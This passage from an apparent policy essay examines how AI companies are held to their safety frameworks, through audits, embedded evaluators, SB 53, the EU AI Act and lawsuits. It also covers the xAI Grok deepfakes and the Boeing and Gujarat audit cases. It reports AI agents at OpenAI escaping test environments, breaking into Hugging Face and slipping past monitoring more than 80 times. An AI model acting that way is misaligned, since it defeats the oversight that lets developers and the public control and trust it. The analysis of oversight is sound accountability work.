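Nearly five months later, dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which summarised a WIRED investigation. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was itself facing lawsuits that put the responsibility on the company.

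India ordered X to review Grok's technical safeguards and governance. California's attorney general, the British media regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. The Commission's investigation was still a test of whether Europe could enforce its existing rules when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) assessed it in December 2026. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week.

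The Commission had fined X €120 million in late 2025, but that was for misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging the fine in court with US government support, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Even without a Commission decision on Grok, SpaceX put the related legal risks at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares to the public, Clubic reported.

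### How much of this came from Musk

If routine conversations matter more than speeches, as the factory studies suggest, Musk was unusually well placed to influence his staff. After leaving his government role in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. He repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok, in meetings, so staff saw every day that he wanted it to rise. His public warnings about AI, by contrast, do not seem to have made xAI careful.

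xAI asked staff to sign a waiver about working with sexual material weeks before Musk left government, so the change of direction had begun before he returned to the office. But he was chief executive throughout and may have ordered the change from Washington.

Inexperience is another possible cause. Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and in March 2026 he said that it "was not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Safety staff at X often could not work out which xAI team to contact, and warnings can get lost that way even at a company whose leaders want to hear them. But disorganisation would not fully explain the problem if staff consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk himself, as one source told Gold.

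The tiny safety team is harder to separate from leadership. xAI was powering a $20 billion data centre in Mississippi, so it could afford more than three safety researchers, and the decision not to hire them is itself a leadership signal.

Competition gave xAI a motive to loosen its rules. Grok had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and a company that far behind may gain most by offering what the leaders refuse to. After the scandal began, Grok rose into the top ten, and it averaged 72% more downloads a day in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. OpenAI and Google also wanted users, but kept stricter limits on editing pictures of people. But their products were not built into a large social network, so a similar lapse would probably have spread more slowly.

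Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that companies can build guardrails that detect a child in a picture and make the AI more cautious. These guardrails slow the product down, use more computing and sometimes block harmless requests. xAI therefore had to decide whether to accept these drawbacks, and Musk had reportedly just complained about its existing restrictions.

X announced that its January 2026 restrictions would block the images only where they were illegal, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that Grok's app would still make them for users in the United States. The chief executive, the product and the competitors were the same everywhere, but the restriction depended on local law. Musk's attitude may explain why the company did no more than the law required, but it did not stop the company from adding restrictions where they were mandatory.

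Musk's stated priorities changed little. In February he told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Yet xAI was recruiting more safety staff by then, and its documentation later improved. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has separate sections on child safety, weapons and attempts to bypass safeguards. The company published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August and revised it five days later, with a changelog listing the test results it had corrected.

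Regulators may not be solely responsible for that. SpaceX's lawyers and prospective investors also had reasons to want better records, and WIRED reported that safety groups had written a letter arguing that xAI's record could affect how investors viewed the combined company. The pressure also didn't improve everything. About seven weeks before it published that careful changelog, xAI removed the numerical limits from its safety framework without explanation.

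## Auditors, expert panels and evaluators inside the company

Outsiders could tell that xAI had exceeded its own limit on dishonesty because the company had published both the limit and the score. Now that xAI has dropped the limit, someone would have to question people inside the company to find out how it treats its rules. Aviation has more experience with this kind of inquiry than AI does. In February 2024, an expert panel reported on Boeing after spending a year reading its documents and interviewing its staff.

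### Boeing on paper and on the factory floor

Congress ordered the review in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, chose the panel's members, including a psychologist at NASA who worked on safety culture there.

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to more than 1,000 Boeing employees, who inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests. Safety testers at an AI company are in a similar position, since they too may have to delay a product their employer wants to sell. Congress asked the panel how well Boeing had instilled in its FAA delegates "a commitment to safety above all other priorities".

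According to the panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, one team analysed more than 100 of Boeing's policies and procedures. Another reviewed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had run. Panel members also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with assembly workers, senior executives, a member of Boeing's board and the FAA staff who oversee the company.

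Boeing's written procedures matched international and American standards for managing safety. Since 2019 it had set up a board committee on safety, a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up and the post of chief aerospace safety officer. The chairman told shareholders that "Safety remains paramount".

In the interviews, many employees could not explain Boeing's safety-culture programme. They did not know which reporting system to use, or when. They doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, but managers did not always enter those reports in the official system. Managers who decided on pay and discipline could also end up investigating complaints from their own part of the company. Boeing had assigned new supervisors to protect the engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf, but some of these engineers said they had hardly dealt with the new supervisors and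 still answered to the old ones.

The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and everyone else on safety culture. It did not quantify the disconnect or compare Boeing with another manufacturer, so we can't tell whether Boeing was unusual.

The panel thought employees were confused partly because the safety documents were complicated and kept changing, so executives' attitudes may not fully explain their confusion. For example, Boeing revised its main safety manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the revision only as "Major Rewrite". Under the standard Zhu applied to AI companies, any material change in that revision would count as silent.

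The panel calculated from a public filing that product safety made up about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022. A bonus formula is a public but imperfect signal of leaders' priorities, because a board that would dismiss an executive over a crash may see no need to include safety in the formula. The panel also asked Boeing for figures on whether its measures to protect the delegated engineers were working, but Boeing did not provide any.

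### The Justice Department's findings

In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken a promise to run a compliance programme that would prevent and detect fraud. Boeing had made that promise, among others, to avoid a trial after prosecutors charged it in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. Quartz reported that Boeing believed it had honoured the agreement.

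The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons, which are the department's view and not an admission by Boeing. One concerned work done out of sequence. When an aircraft moves on before workers finish a step, someone has to return to it later, which makes mistakes more likely. Boeing's own assessments from 2021 to 2023 warned that this could lead it to deliver an unairworthy plane. Even so, the department wrote, senior executives "prioritized the movement of aircraft through Boeing's factories".

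The other reasons concerned record-keeping. Workers sometimes removed parts without recording it, so nobody could verify that the parts had been reinstalled properly. Others stamped work as complete when it wasn't. Boeing received hundreds of reports of stamping violations and responded with training, but did too little to test whether the training had worked. At one plant in South Carolina, the employees involved in false stamping did not understand the stamping policy.

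If the department is right, executives put speed ahead of a risk they had been warned about, as the leadership explanation predicts. But employees who don't understand a rule may break it under any chief executive, and the department did not try to work out how much each cause contributed.

According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including seven addressed to the FAA alone. The criminal case took longer to resolve. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) filed a proposed plea agreement in July 2024, but a judge rejected it that December.

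In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution. In return Boeing admitted the original fraud and agreed to pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the crash victims' families. It also promised to spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. The agreement lasts until at least May 2027 unless the department ends it early.

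Until then, a consultant assesses Boeing's compliance programme. Boeing proposed the candidate and pays the fees, but the department had to approve the choice. Boeing may reject the consultant's recommendations if it tells the department why. Under the agreement, a consultant who suspects misconduct by senior management should preferably report it directly to the department instead of the company.

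### Questions that a policy cannot answer

Much of what the panel learned came from simple questions. Someone reviewing an AI company could ask similar ones:

- What does the safety framework require before this model comes out? Many Boeing employees couldn't describe the programme they were part of.
- If you found a problem, who would investigate it, and does that person influence your pay?
- What happened the last time somebody reported one? At Boeing, people who filed reports often never learned the outcome.
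- Who really decides whether you get another week? The organisation chart may be out of date, as it was for some of Boeing's engineers.
- How do you know the rule works? This one is for executives. Boeing counted how many people had finished their safety training but did not measure what they had learned.

Evaluators can look for a disconnect between levels of a company by asking people at different levels the same question and comparing their answers, which they cannot do if they interview only executives. In the imaginary example of the chief executive Varga, testers cut a ten-day test to six days because they had learned the consequences of running late. Someone who read only the company's records would find that the testers had finished before every launch, but a tester who was asked might explain why the test now takes six days.

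A tester might hold back in an interview. Some Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons staff may not speak openly. They may fear retaliation, think that nothing will change, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. If their pay depends on the company's success, they also have a financial reason to keep quiet.

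Staff at OpenAI may also think of Korbak, who said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Whatever the true reason for the firing, the next employee who meets with METR has probably heard about it.

Private interviews can help, and so can interviewing many people, because a remark is harder to trace to one person when an evaluator has spoken to 250 people rather than five.

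### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Boeing could not choose or dismiss the panel, but most auditors work for the company they audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

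The auditors falsely reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The researchers worked with the state regulator for two years and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Other engineers then went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if the repeat readings confirmed theirs.

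Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. That improvement is modest, but the researchers changed only how the audits worked.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on plants in the new system while continuing to misreport readings at the others. The difference came from the incentives they worked under. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so neither incompetence nor the character of particular auditors can explain the false reports.

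The researchers introduced the changes together, so the main comparison cannot show whether the repeat checks mattered more than the central pool. It's also unclear how well the results apply to AI. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again, but a second review of whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk would produce only another opinion. The regulator in Gujarat could also shut plants down, which gave them a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate.

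A reviewer paid by the company can still be critical, as Quinn Emanuel was of Cruise's leaders. But Cruise had already lost its permits and its chief executive by then, so it had something to gain from a frank report. Quinn Emanuel also left out the internal discussions at its other client, General Motors. A client's influence may be easier to see in what a reviewer leaves out than in false statements.

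### Checking a company against its own framework

Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside body checks whether an AI company follows its own safety framework but does not judge whether the framework is good. Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission such reviews.

Frameworks are vague, so Homewood and colleagues suggest translating them into specific checks before the review begins. For example, if a framework requires a biology test before "release", the company could require a signed test report before any customer gets access, even if the product is called a preview. The reviewer would then only have to compare the date of the report with the date of first access. Dunne, the imaginary chief executive who asked on launch day whether a preview counted as a release, would have had to settle the question months earlier, when no launch depended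 on the answer.

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence that a reviewer could use into four kinds:

| Kind of evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with senior executives |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, descriptions of how a process works |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, direct access to models |

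In the least demanding version of a review, an accounting firm would look only at structural evidence. The company would announce that the review had taken place but might keep the result private, and it would not have to delay anything if it failed. Boeing would probably have passed a review like this, because its documents were in order and the reviewer would have interviewed senior executives but not the employees who disagreed with them.

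The most thorough review uses all four kinds of evidence and brings in AI specialists. The company would publish a summary and delay certain releases until it followed its framework in key areas. This review would have a good chance of finding a gap between policy and practice, but the company would still choose and pay the reviewer.

Homewood and colleagues recognise that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small audit firm may depend on one client for much of its income. They recommend a reviewer that sells the company no other services, such as consulting. This removes one conflict of interest but leaves the one that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. They also point out that auditors have a reputation to protect, but Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval to work and still left most violations unreported.

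### How much an auditor has to take on trust

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

At level 1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular AI system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

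Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier model developers in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, even a good audit of an AI company depends partly on the company's honesty, and auditors may miss something important that executives are hiding.

Still, they want auditors to examine how a company makes decisions about safety, as well as its models. Auditors would see governance records, interview staff and check how the company divides its computing power. With that access, an auditor could have established how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received, though not what the promise of 20% had meant.

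Several of Brundage and colleagues' proposals resemble parts of the Gujarat experiment. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a new body would audit the auditors, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the readings. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of its many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, and so have a professional interest in more audits. That does not make their argument wrong, and several of the changes they want would make auditors' work harder.

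### Evaluators with a desk in the office

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that outside evaluators should work inside the company, with much the same access as employees to its systems, staff and documents. Evaluators can ask follow-up questions more easily in person than through a lawyer, and they can compare what they are told with what they see. Other industries already do this; the American nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two inspectors at every power plant.

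METR made the first such visit to an AI company in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the AI agents Anthropic uses internally. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI agreed to further visits and they spent six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

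In October, METR reported on a separate test at OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood had spent three weeks on the test with deep access.

The assessors found gaps in monitoring at both companies. That is strong evidence for the method, since one person at Anthropic needed only three weeks to find weaknesses that the company didn't know about and that nobody could have found by reading its safety policy.

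None of these visitors investigated executives, though. METR and Redwood studied why OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, not how OpenAI's executives had responded to the earlier warnings about monitoring. The public learned about those warnings and the executives' response from The New York Times.

| Review | Who chose the reviewer | Who controlled publication | Did it cover executives' decisions? |
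|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel at Boeing | The FAA, on orders from Congress | The panel, which had to leave out Boeing's confidential information | Yes, including bonuses and the board's statements |
| Compliance consultant at Boeing | Boeing, with the Justice Department's approval | The department; reports are normally confidential | Partly, through the compliance programme and any misconduct |
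| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR, though some context came out without a note each time | No |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI and the evaluators, by agreement | OpenAI could remove almost anything not already public | No |

METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, apart from free use of their models. This makes it less dependent on those companies than Gujarat's auditors were on the plants they audited. But METR still needs a company's permission to return, and a company that disliked a report could refuse.

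### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that he promised the evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support but did not go as far.

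Under both promises, the company still chooses its evaluator. Both are also voluntary, and a company can withdraw a promise after years of keeping it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment.

Amodei limited what Anthropic could cut from the evaluators' reports. It could remove material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, a security risk or confidential to somebody else, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. These terms are much better than the ones METR and Redwood had when they investigated the attack at OpenAI.

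However, much of the evidence about leadership signals is commercially sensitive, such as a planned launch date, the testing budget or an email about a competitor's next model. Legal privilege could cover a lawyer's advice on whether a rule applies, which was the subject of the dispute between Murati and Altman over GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic could follow Amodei's rules in good faith and still remove most of what an outsider would need to judge its executives. As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators say whether removing material affects their conclusions.

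They recommend starting with three technical subjects: how the company monitors its AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models do what people intend. Executive decisions aren't on the list, but they also want evaluators to attend relevant meetings, where evaluators could see whether people follow the written decision process. An evaluator in the room when Keller postponed a launch, or when Varga asked why the safety team was always late, would learn more about enforcement than from a system card.

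People may behave differently when an evaluator is present. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Executives might also be more careful about what they say, which would be fine if they were equally careful when the evaluator was absent. Evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the people they evaluate. Rotating them would help, although each new person would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

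Who hears about a serious finding also matters. Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee responsible for safety review the findings, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board or a similar body, and to the government only if that fails. This order is sensible for a technical fault, but it works less well if the concern is that the chief executive has been overriding the safety team, because the senior employee probably reports to the chief executive. Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department handles this better, since it favours reporting suspicions about senior management outside the company at once.

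### Audits in Illinois and Washington

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, as Charnock and colleagues note. A company therefore can't cancel the audit if it expects a bad result. But "retain" suggests that the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it could choose a different one the following year. Gujarat had a similar arrangement before the experiment, in which audits were compulsory but the auditor needed to please the plant.

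A compliance audit also covers little of what executives do. If a framework says that the chief executive must approve each release after reading the test results, an auditor can check for a signature and a date, but would have no particular reason to ask whether the chief executive had spent the previous month telling the testers to hurry.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of all kinds). The White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

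Here too, the companies hire the auditors, and a promise to hire one does not stop a company from replacing an auditor it finds too strict. Auditors hired on time will start a month before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Whether the auditors examine executives' decisions may depend on what those standards require. If the standards cover only documents and technical controls, a company like Boeing in 2023 could do well in an audit.

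A government that wanted to copy Gujarat could create a common fund that companies pay into, assign auditors to companies at random, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. The fund would be the easiest part to set up now. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do this work. Random assignment achieves little if the same two or three evaluators would end up at every company. Repeat tests would need at least one more team competent to run them and willing to tell the first team that it was wrong.

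## Laws that hold AI companies to their own safety policies

An auditor who finds that a company has broken its own safety policy can report the breach but cannot fine or sue the company. A California law now lets officials do both, and the European Union and New York have passed similar laws. Officials can also use older consumer-protection laws against a company that misleads the public about the safety of its work.

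### What California's SB 53 requires

California's governor signed *SB 53* in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its main requirements apply to developers of the most capable models whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. Each must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Many companies had already promised in Seoul to write and publish one. The law adds a requirement to implement it, so a company that ignores its framework now breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

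SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a company must describe how it secures unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry this out, a requirement Boeing could easily have met because its documents were in order.

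SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper points out that the law does not define the term. Zhu had to write his own definition to count silent revisions, and a company's lawyers could choose a narrower one. SB 53 probably covers xAI's decision to drop its numerical limits on 30 June 2026. If so, xAI owed the public a justification by the end of July, but Zhu found none.

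Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law bans misleading statements about compliance and protects some employees who report breaches.

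Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter a company of this size. In early 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour. But fines can add up over several violations, and a lawsuit also brings subpoenas, bad press and nervous investors, so a company could lose much more than the fine.

### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53 because it requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models, regardless of their own policies. Under SB 53, a company can escape a burdensome promise by deleting it and explaining why, but the AI Act would still require it to assess and reduce those risks. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and has them write a safety framework, keep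 to it and report serious incidents.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta didn't sign, but it still has to obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, its AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a company to fix a problem. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

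Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. It is less clear how readily the office will use them. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and to report incidents within 72 hours. Before the governor signed the final version in March 2026, legislators brought it closer to California's law. They cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

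Both state laws could be short-lived. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the model's system card, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but was treating it as if it had, "activating the associated safeguards".

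OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such a model against both misuse by customers and misalignment, in which the model itself deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. OpenAI described several safeguards against misuse, such as automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced features.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Gallagher writes for, alleged that OpenAI released the model without the second kind. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore SB 53.

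OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It said it had clarified its intent in the system card. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. Gallagher notes that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that autonomy. A safeguard against models that hide their abilities would therefore apply only after OpenAI had found an ability it could not reliably test for.

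Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI wrote it, and in contract disputes courts often read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a safety framework the same way. The clarification may have been a material modification if it changed what the framework required, but if it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI owed no separate justification.

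There is also a case for leniency toward OpenAI. It had rated the model High as a precaution, and if that had led to a fine, the company might have waited for definitive evidence the next time. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic, where a finding of danger could have led to a pause.

No official ruling, fine or lawsuit over the allegation is publicly known. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. His office may have lacked that expertise in February, or it may have agreed with OpenAI.

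The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, which the framework required for large-scale internal use of a model. These doubts show that the uncertainty over OpenAI's duties continued beyond one model launch, though they do not show that the safeguard would have prevented the attack.

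### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack under two broad laws that long predate SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without the safeguards it adds to released models. In the weeks before the attack, the state says, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Meanwhile, according to the complaint, OpenAI was assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

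The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development". This is close to the claim that leadership determines enforcement, but it remains an allegation, and the state seems to have had little inside evidence for it. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which would reveal little about what executives told their staff.

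California says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The gap alone does not prove that OpenAI deceived anyone, because some of the other incidents may have been minor, or so recent that OpenAI was still investigating them. SB 53 requires companies to report critical incidents to the state, not to publish every loss of control. But the attorney general says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, so the state may not know how serious the undisclosed ones were.

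The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The penalty for each defendant would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers as a million violations. Whatever the penalty, the orders may matter more because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

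*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI companies had found. He added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general. The break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta support his point that other companies share the problem, but they do not address the charge that OpenAI misled people about how closely it watched its tests.

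### Why use general law

California has not publicly explained why it relied on general law when it had a new statute for frontier AI, SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision. SB 53 could still play a role, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

One likely reason is that SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own written framework. OpenAI had not given the models behind the attack a Critical rating, so its framework may not have required safeguards while those models were being developed. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework could become another argument over wording, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. Under general law, the state can argue that the tests were dangerous and the public assurances misleading, whatever the framework required.

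The remedies are another possible reason, since fines of up to $1 million would not in themselves make OpenAI change its tests.

The state has a third way to bind OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed in 2025 when he cleared the company's restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. OpenAI can rewrite its framework on its own, but it cannot change this agreement without the state.

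Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of having no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models. They cite executives' warnings as evidence, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". If courts accept such warnings as proof that a company knew of a danger, lawyers may advise executives to stop giving them. Public statements would then reveal even less about what executives think of safety.

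### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate business practices that may be unfair or deceptive to consumers. Citing a person familiar with the inquiry, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October 2026. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas.

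The FTC could use marketing materials and incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what happened during testing. It also planned to make top executives testify, and Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Refusing to answer a subpoena carries legal risks, unlike declining a reporter's questions about why a test was short.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. Like SB 53, the FTC's power over deception is limited when a company says little about safety, because officials then have little to prove false.

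### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Research on air pollution offers better evidence about the effect of legal pressure than these unfinished cases. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and correcting their own violations, and Short and Toffel examined under what conditions these commitments led to better compliance.

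Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

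The finding about surveillance supports the idea that law matters. It also suggests a way to ease competitive pressure, since a company has less to lose by keeping a promise if inspectors are watching its rivals too. The finding about threats gives some support to the leadership explanation, because managers who volunteer a commitment may believe in it more than those who make one to avoid punishment. However, Short and Toffel did not assign inspections or threats at random, and the facilities that volunteered may have been better run.

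These results suggest a weakness in SB 53, which allows fines for companies that do not write a framework but provides for little of the close surveillance that made promises more reliable. A Clean Air Act inspector can visit a factory and measure its emissions, but California's attorney general mostly has to rely on what companies publish and report, or issue subpoenas after something has gone wrong. The AI Office's right to evaluate models is closer to an inspector's visit.

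### Whether the law works on unwilling executives

Laws can change what a company does even when its leaders' priorities stay the same. Musk's stated priorities changed little, but X promised to restrict Grok's pictures where the law required it, and xAI added periodic audits to its framework to comply with SB 53.

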